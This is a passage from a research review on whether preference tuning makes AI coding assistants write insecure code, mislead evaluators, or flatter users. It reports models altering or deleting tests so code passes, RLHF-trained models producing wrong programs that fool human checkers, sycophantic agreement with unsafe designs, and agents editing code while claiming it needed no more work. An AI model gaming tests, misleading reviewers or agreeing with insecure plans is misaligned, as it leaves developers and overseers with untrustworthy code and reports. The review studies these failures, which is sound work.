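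Results for newer models are less complete. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* tested Claude Fable 5, with the 25.1% result described earlier. Secure Code Warrior's *AI Trust Index* also includes Claude Fable 5 and ranks Claude Sonnet 5 higher, but its scores only compare models with one another and don't measure how often the code is insecure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (November 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote secure, working code for 31.4%, 52.5% and 38.9% of tasks on three different benchmarks. None of these tests covers the flagship models released that month.

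Benchmark results vary too widely for any single figure to describe the security of AI-written code. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), 29.2% of the working samples from four open-weight models failed the security tests, less than half the share in the SusVibes results. All these figures come from models that had completed every stage of training, so even a very bad score cannot show that preference tuning was responsible.

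### Rival explanations

Flawed training code is the explanation with the most direct support. Before any tuning, the base models in He and colleagues' study wrote insecure programs about 41% of the time. *Broken by Default* (2026), by Blain and Noiseux, who run the security company Cobalt AI, found a similar pattern in finished models. Their own analysis tool found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of 3,500 programs from seven models. In a typical case, C code requested memory for a list without checking whether the calculated size was too large for the computer to represent. Blain and Noiseux argue that public C code mostly omits this check and that the models learned to omit it too.

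*Poison with Style* (2026) complicates this account. It scanned 6 million public code files and fine-tuned models on the ones that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable. This did not significantly increase the rate of some serious weaknesses, including SQL injection. But fine-tuning involves much less training than a model originally receives, and the test used random prompts on which the models wrote vulnerable code less than 2% of the time before fine-tuning. Few of those prompts may have given the models an opportunity to make such mistakes.

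Later training could have failed to remove the bad habits because it rewards code for passing tests, which insecure code can also do. Kabanov's results fit this idea, since the newer models write working code far more often but most of it still contains the flaw. A model that learns from test results may even learn to cheat. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes models that alter or delete tests to make their code pass. Still, training that doesn't reward security need not make code less secure. Reasoning models usually receive a lot of training that rewards passing tests, and they did slightly better than other models in Veracode's tests.

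Generated code may be insecure partly because the request doesn't mention security. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), the compliance company Vanta gave three Claude models four tasks without mentioning security. The code contained between 47% and 88% of the protections on Vanta's checklist. Adding one sentence, which said that the data was sensitive and that the SOC 2 security standard applied, raised this to between 86% and 100%. The models hashed passwords without being asked, because login systems are normally written that way. They often left out protections that need a separate step, such as encrypting a storage area after creating it. The study covered only 24 pieces of code, which the researchers inspected but did not run.

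*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) also found that giving models the relevant security requirements raised the share of tasks that passed every security test from 44.1% to 78.0%. The share that was both secure and functional did not rise significantly, mostly because the stricter code failed functional tests that depended on details missing from the task. Incomplete instructions may therefore explain some of the measured insecurity, though some of the measured improvement may come from code that no longer passes the functional tests.

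Silence about security cannot be the whole explanation, however. Lagonsin reports cases in which a model named the right defence in its planning notes but still wrote vulnerable code, and a general reminder to follow good security practice helped only a little. Blain and Noiseux found that models identified 70 of 89 vulnerable programs when asked to review their own work. They take this as proof that the models can recognise the flaws but fail to apply that knowledge. All 89 programs were vulnerable, though, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%. Without secure programs for comparison, the result overstates the models' ability to recognise flaws.

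Preference tuning could contribute to this gap between knowledge and practice, for example by training models to omit checks that users find tedious. But a model that had learned from careless public code and passed incomplete tests would behave similarly. Base models already produce these weaknesses, so preference tuning can only preserve them, add to them, or remove fewer of them than a better training signal would.

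Researchers could measure how preference tuning affects the code without human participants, by running security and functional tests on the two copies of Tülu 3 mentioned earlier. They would need more than He and colleagues' 60 tasks to detect a change of two or three points. The result would also depend on Tülu 3's preference data, and a product that learns from accepted suggestions could behave differently.

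## Whether preference tuning makes wrong code more convincing

Even if preference tuning didn't make a model's code less secure, developers might still keep more of the insecure code if they became worse at catching it. The closest evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025), which studied programs that give wrong results rather than insecure ones. Critics have since found serious problems in how the researchers trained their models.

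### The programming experiment

Wen and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, to imitate correct solutions from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic exercises. Each exercise has about 34 tests on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. They then trained the model further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

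No collection of human judgements about programs was large enough to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot to see how people checked code. Participants mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers designed the training reward to imitate this habit. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its exercise, meaning those that the initial model's programs passed most often, and 0 otherwise.

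Ten students, mainly of computer science or electronic engineering, then judged whether programs the model wrote before and after this training were correct. All had experience with Python. There were originally 20 students, but a trial round screened out those who cheated or tested carelessly. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model had written it, and nobody saw the same exercise twice.

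The study also included two question-answering experiments. In both, a different model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to check that choice against the story. The reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments in one experiment and from votes on Chatbot Arena in the other. Each experiment covered 250 questions or exercises.

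| | Programming | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators approved | +14.3 points | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 31.3%, 45.7% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 29.6%, 47.9% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the programs written after training, the students did only slightly better than a coin toss.

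Suppose a model gets 650 of 1,000 programs wrong, roughly as many as the initial model did. Evaluators would approve about 192 of those wrong programs at the first false approval rate and about 311 at the second. At the second rate, training would have had to reduce the wrong programs from 650 to about 400 for evaluators to approve only 192 of them.

The false approval rates cover only the 100 or so exercises that both versions got wrong, which makes the comparison fairer because the wrong programs attempt the same exercises. A bigger weakness is that there were only ten student evaluators. Nine of them made more errors on the later programs, but the statistical test gave p = 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Another ten students might not have produced a significant result.

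Lack of effort does not seem to explain the errors. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. However, the payment scheme rewarded guessing. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9 and an incorrect one $1, so a student who guessed would earn $5 on average, compared with $2 for saying they were unsure. This may have raised the false approval rate for both versions, but it doesn't explain why the rate was higher for one of them.

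### How wrong programs got through

The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one published example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The initial model's program for the same exercise passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its error was easier to find. In two other examples, the trained model's program did better than the initial model's on the full set, so some of the more convincing programs were also closer to being right.

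Students often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, which is an improvement in itself but also removed clues that had helped students reject programs with other faults.

The later model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short named pieces of code that each do one job) and more branching. In one case, the initial model had put the main logic in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The later model's program used nested loops and conditions, so evaluators relied on tests instead, and the program passed them all.

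### What the reward was

To find out whether the easy tests caused the problem, Wen and colleagues trained another version that earned a reward only for passing every test. Evaluators judged its programs on 160 of the 250 exercises. Correctness improved, the false approval rate rose much less, and evaluators' confidence better predicted whether they were right. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to make wrong programs much more convincing. The problem comes from rewarding something that differs from correctness, and AI critics and training for legible code are also meant to narrow that gap.

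But no one rated programs during training, when the reward came from two tests instead. To justify this reward, the researchers compared it with the students' verdicts. The correlation between them was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another, and higher than the 0.49 between the students' verdicts and true correctness. The reward is therefore a reasonable approximation of the judgment of someone who tries a program on only a couple of inputs. A developer who accepts a suggestion, runs it once and keeps it gives a coding assistant much the same signal.

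The reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment resembles a vote between two pieces of code less closely, because readability had no effect on it. Developers in the TRACE study gave extra weight to clear, explicit code, so training on their votes should discourage the tangled style that Wen and colleagues observed. The students' difficulty in reading the later programs is probably the result least likely to carry over to real preference tuning.

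The experiment is also evidence about training on test results. A company could stop training on human preferences and still get more convincing wrong programs if its tests were too easy.

### The dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the study's code and reran part of it for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track). They found that the software had cut off the programming exercises at 384 tokens (words or parts of words). Roughly a third of the exercises were longer, so the model saw only part of them. Its answers were also limited to 384 tokens.

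Both limits could have made the code harder to read. A program that runs past the output limit is cut off and probably fails its tests, so training could favor dense code. A model that receives only part of the task may also add branches for cases that the missing text might mention.

Even so, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming result. That seems right. The limits may account for some of the tangled style, but a reward for passing easy tests better explains why wrong programs passed the students' tests. The version trained on all the tests presumably had the same limits, but its false approval rate rose much less.

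The question-answering experiments had worse problems. The reward models never received the story, so they could not assess whether an answer was true. The model in training received only the story's opening. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these openings, it classified 86% to 88% as lacking enough information to settle the answer. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When the critics reran the original training, their models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

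Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes by supplying the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and having the model reason before it answered. They report that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. In another run, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. That fall, the original warning sign, therefore also depended on the older model or its instructions.

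This weakens the case against preference tuning in particular, because the Chatbot Arena version was the only one of the three whose reward came from users' votes. The programming result is better supported, but it involved no votes.

The repair does not show that people would judge the new model's answers accurately, though. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The new model is still wrong 28% of the time, and its remaining errors could be more convincing than before. The critics also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say misleading behaviour has already appeared in products trained on user feedback, but they question how much of it occurs in ordinary training on annotators' judgements.

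In a reply printed in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately built the flaws into the rewards to imitate judges with limited time or information. They point out that they never instructed the models to deceive anyone, trained them on deceptive examples, or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that many companies cut off long inputs during training because they lack the computing power to process them, although leading laboratories may not need to.

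A reader commenting on the critique objects that the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice. In the reader's view, the study shows only that RLHF with bugs in it might produce a misleading model. The objection is fair for the question-answering experiments, since according to the critics the paper never mentions the missing stories. It is weaker for the programming experiment, where the paper describes the two-test reward, although the critics found no mention of the length limits there either.

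### Later evidence

A search in December 2026 found no repeat of the programming study with human evaluators. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a related question without human evaluators by training small coding models on 250 short Python exercises. One copy of each model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and another for passing a separate set of about 105 per exercise.

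The main model did almost equally well on new exercises whether it was trained with more tests or fewer. After 400 training steps, the copy trained with more tests was ahead by 0.2 percentage points. The copy trained with fewer tests was sometimes rewarded for programs that failed the larger set, and Zhang confirmed real bugs in 45% to 63% of these programs, depending on the model. But such programs did not become more common during training, and the models had already been writing the same wrong programs before it began.

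Zhang takes this as a sign that training preserved existing mistakes and did not teach the models to exploit the tests. The results don't contradict Wen and colleagues, who used a larger model, harder exercises and deliberately easy tests, and who measured people's judgements. But they suggest a less dramatic explanation for that study's findings. If training removes programs that fail easy tests, the remaining wrong programs will be ones that pass. People who rely on those tests will then approve a larger share of the wrong programs, even if the model has learned nothing about how people check code. The effect on a developer who approves the program is the same either way, but "learning to mislead" may be too strong a description.

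Neither experiment looked at the explanations that chat assistants write around their code. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied misleading language outside programming. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. A coding assistant's explanations might change in the same way, independently of any sycophancy.

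### Whether a security flaw is easier to hide

The students in Wen and colleagues' study were looking for functional bugs, where a program fails to do what it should. With many security flaws, the program does its job but also does something extra. *Testing for Software Security*, a 2002 article in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, argues that testers neglect these side effects because they are trained to notice missing or incorrect output. *Red-Team Application Security Testing* describes a program that sent email correctly but also wrote the text to unprotected temporary storage. People had probably tested sending mail thousands of times without noticing this.

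Schneier exaggerates when he goes further and argues, in *Why Computers Are Insecure*, that no amount of functional testing can uncover a security flaw. The student-table query built by joining strings fails on the name O'Brien because of the apostrophe, so a tester with a realistic list of surnames would find the fault without thinking about attackers. But two or three easy tests would probably miss it, and most flaws have no such obvious symptom.

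Reading the code gives a less one-sided picture. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change to a Java program that manages staff holidays. Everyone's version contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws, so the study allows a direct comparison:

| Security flaw in the code | Reviewers | Found the security flaw | Found the ordinary bug |
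|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 65% | 49% |
| No check for a negative quantity | 66 | 21% | 56% |

Reviewers found the SQL injection more often than the ordinary bug, and the missing check much less often than either. Both vulnerabilities come from trusting a user's input, but SQL injection is a textbook example that many reviewers recognised on sight. Braz and colleagues then told all the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability. After this warning, 13 of the 28 people who had overlooked the SQL injection found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had overlooked the missing check. Some reviewers mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

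Reviewers also find far fewer security flaws if nobody mentions security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) told 150 participants to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests. Of the 33 who received no further instruction, one noticed that the program could write passwords to an error log, and seven noticed that it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Of 41 others asked to look for security problems, 19 found the first flaw and 25 found the second. One participant who missed the password leak said they had been concentrating on structure and readability.

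The students in Wen and colleagues' study had to decide whether a program was correct, and they earned more if they got it right. Developers are seldom asked whether a suggestion is secure before they accept it, so they can miss a flaw even if nothing about the code's appearance hides it.

Security flaws can be easier to catch than functional bugs because a reviewer can recognise MD5 or a query built by joining strings without knowing exactly what the program is for. This helps mainly with flaws that show up in a small piece of code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Google's Chromium OS project, found that reviewers were more likely to identify problems they could understand from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function. They more often missed problems that required running the program or understanding a larger part of it, such as faults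 in how it manages logins. Automatic tools can also miss familiar types of flaw. In the tests by Blain and Noiseux, CodeQL detected none of the 90 vulnerable programs it scanned.

A security flaw should usually be easier to hide than a functional bug, unless it follows a pattern the reviewer already knows. But preference tuning wouldn't necessarily hide it further. In the programming experiment, wrong programs tended to fail the first test, so training could raise the reward a lot by removing the obvious failures. Insecure programs usually pass such tests from the start, and if nobody notices a flaw, disguising it earns no extra reward. The false approval rate for insecure code is therefore probably high before tuning, and it may have less room to rise than the rate Wen and colleagues measured.

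Tuning matters more once some raters notice a flaw and vote against it. The model can then win votes either by fixing the flaw or by writing a version of it that the raters don't recognise, and the outcome probably depends on which is easier to learn. Many of the APPS exercises were too hard for a 7B model to solve, so programs that merely looked right were often the best it could produce. In the repaired question-answering experiment, the model could find the right answer, and it learned to do so.

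A parameterised query is almost as easy to write as one built by joining strings, so votes against SQL injection should mostly lead to real fixes. Access control is harder to get right. Suppose a web page must show patients only their own medical records. Code that checks whether a visitor has logged in looks careful, and it will satisfy a rater who wanted to see a check. But if the code never checks that the record belongs to the visitor, any logged-in patient can read every other patient's file.

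## Whether preference tuning makes assistants too agreeable

In the medical records example, leaving out the second check might have been the developer's own idea. If the developer says the page needs no further protection because patients have to log in, a careful assistant would object, but an agreeable one would write the page as described and perhaps compliment the simple design. Unlike the programs in Wen and colleagues' study, this code doesn't have to mislead anyone, because the developer already believes in the plan.

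Agreeableness can affect both factors in the formula from the first section. If the assistant goes along with an unsafe design, its output is more likely to be insecure. If it leaves out a warning or praises the design, the developer is less likely to fix the result. An assistant may do only one of these, for instance writing the unsafe page but explaining the danger.

### Why preference data can reward agreement

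The usual starting point is a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. According to *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), the study found that assistants trained with human feedback often agreed with a user's stated view, endorsed weak arguments and abandoned correct answers when the user objected. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in a set of human comparisons from Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for these preferences sometimes made a model less truthful.

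Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, caution that most of the evidence that preference tuning increases sycophancy is observational. This evidence often doesn't show whether the increase comes from the learned reward, the training algorithm or both. The rise in sycophantic agreement after OLMo 3's DPO stage is more direct evidence, but the preference data for that stage involved no new human judgements.

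*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues propose. RLHF increases agreement if, among the answers the model already gives, those that endorse the user's view tend to earn higher rewards. This can happen even if raters' favourite answer is an objection. Imagine a developer who writes, "MD5 is fine for storing passwords, right?" The model gives three kinds of answer, with these invented rewards:

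- It agrees and supplies working code (0.6).
- It objects and supplies safer code (0.9).
- It objects but supplies no code (0.1).

If half the objections come with code, their average reward is 0.5, which is lower than the reward for agreement. A small amount of training will then make the model agree more often, although the best answer is still an objection with code. Objections have the higher average reward once more than 62.5% of them come with code. Much longer training would also favour objections with code, because they have the highest reward. So an assistant whose objections usually come with code before tuning is less likely to become agreeable during it.

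*Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper, argues that more preference data cannot solve the problem because people will always tend to mistake agreement for quality. That seems too strong. When the developers in Liu and colleagues' study saw a security difference, they nearly always chose the secure program, so their preferences can reflect security. Companies can also combine preferences with other rewards, and the best-known case of a sycophantic product arose when a company changed that combination.

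### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

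OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

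An invented example shows how this could happen without any change to the main signal itself. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's lead is:

0.1(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.1 − 0.5w

The flattering answer wins as soon as the ratings make up more than 20% of the total reward.

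OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of checks, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

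Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some volunteers try certain models early, and collect feedback that better reflected long-term satisfaction.

This is good evidence that user feedback can help make a deployed product more sycophantic, but it does not show that the thumbs-up signal itself was the cause. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the new signal. Both accounts are also about conversation, not programming.

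The failed A/B test may matter more for coding assistants than the training signal does. If developers like an assistant that never questions their design, it would do well in live trials such as GitHub's, just as the flattering update did with ChatGPT's users.

### Whether people trust an agreeable assistant more

The largest experiments on this question concern personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared answers from 11 models with answers from people. On requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. They also sided with the user in 51% of disputes where members of an online forum had decided the user was wrong. The researchers tested these models between March and August 2025, so the figures do not describe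 today's assistants.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified; for the other half, they had given it the opposite instruction. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

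A 2025 preprint of the same paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports that people in this experiment also rated the approving version's responses 9% higher for quality, trusted its competence and reliability 8% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Participants described the approving and disapproving versions as objective or unbiased about equally often. In a separate experiment, whether the assistant wrote in a warm or machine-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt, so making an assistant sound more neutral would probably not undo the effect of its agreement.

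These differences in trust are modest, and the comparison may exaggerate them. The approving assistant was compared with one that had to call the user's behaviour unreasonable regardless of the facts, so part of the gap may reflect people's dislike of an unfairly critical assistant. One of the other experiments avoided this problem by using disputes in which forum members had already judged the user to be wrong, and it found similar increases in quality ratings and trust. All three experiments varied the assistant's instructions or written answers, not its training, so they show how agreement affects people but not what makes assistants agree.

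### Novices debugging with an agreeable chatbot

Unlike people seeking personal advice, developers can run the code and discover that the assistant was wrong. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether this protects them. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave them two programs, one to predict people's income and the other to predict the quality of wine. Each contained four planted mistakes, such as not allowing for one outcome being ten times as common as the other. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each program, with an agreeable chatbot for one and a less agreeable one for the other.

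Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions first identified the student's misunderstanding and described it to the chatbot. The agreeable version also had instructions to be sycophantic, while the other had no extra instructions and usually corrected the mistake. The researchers encouraged students to include their own theories in their questions, which gave the chatbot something to agree or disagree with.

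The students averaged 49.3% with the less agreeable chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one (p = 0.003), on a scale where 0% means no improvement and 100% means the performance of a fully repaired program. Results varied widely between students, but the agreeable chatbot brought no significant improvement. When a misconception was involved, students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the less agreeable one.

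This was because the agreeable version gave the students worse advice, not because they had become more willing to rely on the chatbot. They relied on the two versions in similar proportions of their work and asked a similar share of questions based on misconceptions. If coding assistants work the same way, agreeableness would cause harm mainly by making the output worse, and more insecure code could end up in programs even if developers kept the same share of the output as before.

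The students rated both chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, which differs from the higher trust that Cheng and colleagues found. But they did not rate the agreeable one lower, although they could see how well their program performed after each change. When asked about differences, 17 of the 24 mentioned nothing related to agreeableness, and 12 of those 17 had noticed no difference. A developer who adopts an insecure design gets even less feedback, since nothing on the screen shows how easily an attacker could get in.

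One student's session shows how training on user ratings could penalise a correct objection. The student told the less agreeable chatbot that the program could not be overfitting, that is, fitting its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The chatbot correctly disagreed. The student ignored the correction and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability, still believing it was wrong. This is only one case, and most students did not react this way, but a developer who is wrong about security could give an assistant a low rating for the same reason.

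The experiment shows that agreeableness can harm programming work, but preference tuning did not cause the difference between the two chatbots. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have amplified the effect. Telling the chatbot what the student had misunderstood probably made the less agreeable version correct students more than an ordinary assistant would. Experienced developers may also have fewer misconceptions for an assistant to endorse.

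### Agents that keep changing finished code

Jiang and colleagues tested whether agents that can edit code themselves would refuse a request that no longer made sense. The request was for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The researchers gave Codex and Claude Code, running five models between them, 50 short textbook algorithms and 10 high-scoring student projects, all in Java. Another model played an inexperienced user who asked ten times for more refactoring but never said what to change or why.

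The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns (about 15%). Standard measures of code quality improved mainly after the first request and then levelled off, but the agents kept changing the code. On the short algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to change the code after about three requests on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after about five. The three GPT models rarely declined before the tenth request. Before their first refusal, the agents had changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original program contained, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 times on the larger student projects.

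Refusals often did not last. Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit the short algorithms, but when the user kept asking, it changed nearly seven times the original number of lines. Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent that gives in like this cannot be relied on to stick to a correct refusal. That is a reasonable worry for security, where a developer under pressure may ask repeatedly for the same shortcut. But needless refactoring does far less harm than exposing patients' records, and an agent that gives in to requests for refactoring may still refuse to write code that exposes them.

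Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited the code in the same turn in which they said it needed no more work. For Claude Opus 4.8 on the student projects, this happened in 71.7% of the turns that contained such a statement. The figure is less reliable than it looks because the researchers found these statements with a keyword search and treated the matches inconsistently. When they checked the search's accuracy, they counted every match in a turn with an edit as a false alarm, but in the results they counted those same turns as contradictions. Some could be real contradictions, while others could be reports that an edit had just completed the work.

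It is also debatable whether this behaviour is sycophancy. The user asked for more changes, and the agent made them. Training agents to follow instructions and finish tasks could produce the same result without any training on human preferences, especially as coding benchmarks reward correct changes but never reward leaving good code alone. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes sycophancy to RLHF, but they did not compare models before and after preference tuning. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason did not stop the unnecessary edits.

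They did not test whether the edited code was secure, or even whether it still worked. The most plausible harm to security is indirect, because large changes take longer to review and make a new weakness easier to miss.

### Stored preferences for insecure practices

Some assistants remember what a developer tells them and apply it in later conversations. A developer might turn off a security check to make debugging easier, mention this as a preference and then forget about it. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such stored preferences affect the code written by ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok. For each of 194 programming tasks in five languages, they stored a preference for an insecure practice relevant to it. They then requested the code in a new conversation, three times with the stored preference and three times without it.

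The stored preferences made vulnerable code more common for every assistant and every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. On the Python tasks, the average increase was 13.8 points for ChatGPT, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen. The researchers matched every preference to its task, so these figures measure how strongly a relevant preference can influence the code, not how often preferences do so in practice. The ChatGPT and Gemini results come from models available in the summer of 2025.

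Two of the study's researchers also read all of ChatGPT's and Gemini's Python answers and recorded whether each vulnerable one mentioned the danger. They repeated the test with the same preference typed directly into the request. The last column below combines the vulnerability and warning rates to show how often a developer would have received vulnerable code with no warning.

| Assistant and condition | Vulnerable answers | Vulnerable answers with a warning | All answers that were vulnerable and had no warning |
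|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no preference | 53.0% | 22.0% | 41% |
| ChatGPT, stored preference | 64.0% | 27.6% | 46% |
| ChatGPT, preference in the request | 61.3% | 67.4% | 20% |
| Gemini, no preference | 55.0% | 13.9% | 47% |
| Gemini, stored preference | 70.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| Gemini, preference in the request | 62.0% | 57.5% | 26% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stored preferences weaken the assistants' tendency to warn, because warnings rose by fewer percentage points than vulnerable answers did. But the share of vulnerable answers that came with a warning rose slightly for both assistants. Developers still received more vulnerable code without a warning, because the assistants produced more vulnerable code overall.

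When the preference was typed into the request, both assistants wrote vulnerable code more often than with no preference, but they warned about it so much more often that vulnerabilities without a warning fell by nearly half or more. An assistant can therefore follow an unsafe request and still warn about the risk. The suspected route to overtrust requires the assistant to follow the request and not mention the risk, which happened mainly when the preference came from memory. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in only 10.3%.

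Old preferences were also hard to displace. When the researchers stored a different insecure preference, both assistants kept the original as well. When the new preference explicitly contradicted the original, ChatGPT replaced the old one, while Gemini stored both but mostly stopped following the old one. Screening preferences before the assistants stored them worked better. A model asked to do this caught all 57 risky preferences in that test, and the assistants' code was as secure as it had been without those preferences.

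The memory feature is meant to make assistants follow stored preferences, so these results need not involve sycophancy. Chen and colleagues also did not compare models from different stages of training. Preference tuning may even have helped create the secure habits that the stored preferences overrode. Many of the new weaknesses involved encryption or secure connections, where the assistants had written more secure code when they had no insecure preference to follow. The researchers attribute this partly to good examples in public code and partly to safety training, which can include RLHF. Running the same tasks on one model before and after preference tuning, with and without the stored preference, would show whether tuning strengthens those habits or makes the model more likely to drop them.

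## Controlled experiments on developers who use an assistant

Whether an agreeable answer or a stored preference causes harm depends on what the developer does with the resulting code. Six experiments have tested this by having people write programs with and without an assistant, then checking the finished code for security weaknesses.

These experiments examine finished code, so their results reflect the combined effect of both factors in the formula. However, they vary whether developers have access to an assistant rather than how the assistant was trained.

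### Five security tasks with and without Codex

The student-table query comes from the best known of the six experiments. Perry and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people to work with Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and 14 to work without it. About two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers told everyone that the problems related to security, gave them two hours and let them search the web. Participants with Codex typed requests into a separate panel and copied whatever they wanted to use. The analysis covers five tasks because a sixth task was too vague.

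| Task | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without Codex | p-value for access to Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 0.018 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0.166 |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 0.562 |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 0.279 |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 0.254 |

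The p-values come from regressions that control for whether participants had taken a security class, whether they were students, and how long they had been programming.

The widest gap was in encryption, where 52% of the answers written with Codex were insecure, compared with 14% of the others. Some participants with Codex used ciphers as weak as letter substitution. On the file task, the code Codex wrote usually checked only that a path began with the permitted folder's name. Such a path can still lead outside the folder, because two dots in a path mean "go up one level". Participants who got this right either already knew about the problem or learned of it while searching the web, and those with Codex may have searched less.

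One participant's work on the signing task shows how insecure code could pass ordinary checks. Codex supplied code that was insecure and lacked a line to load a library. The participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote tests to check that the signing worked, and submitted the code once it passed.

On the C task, by contrast, there was no large difference in security between the groups, although participants with Codex more often let numbers grow too large for the computer to store. Codex often answered requests for C code in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly.

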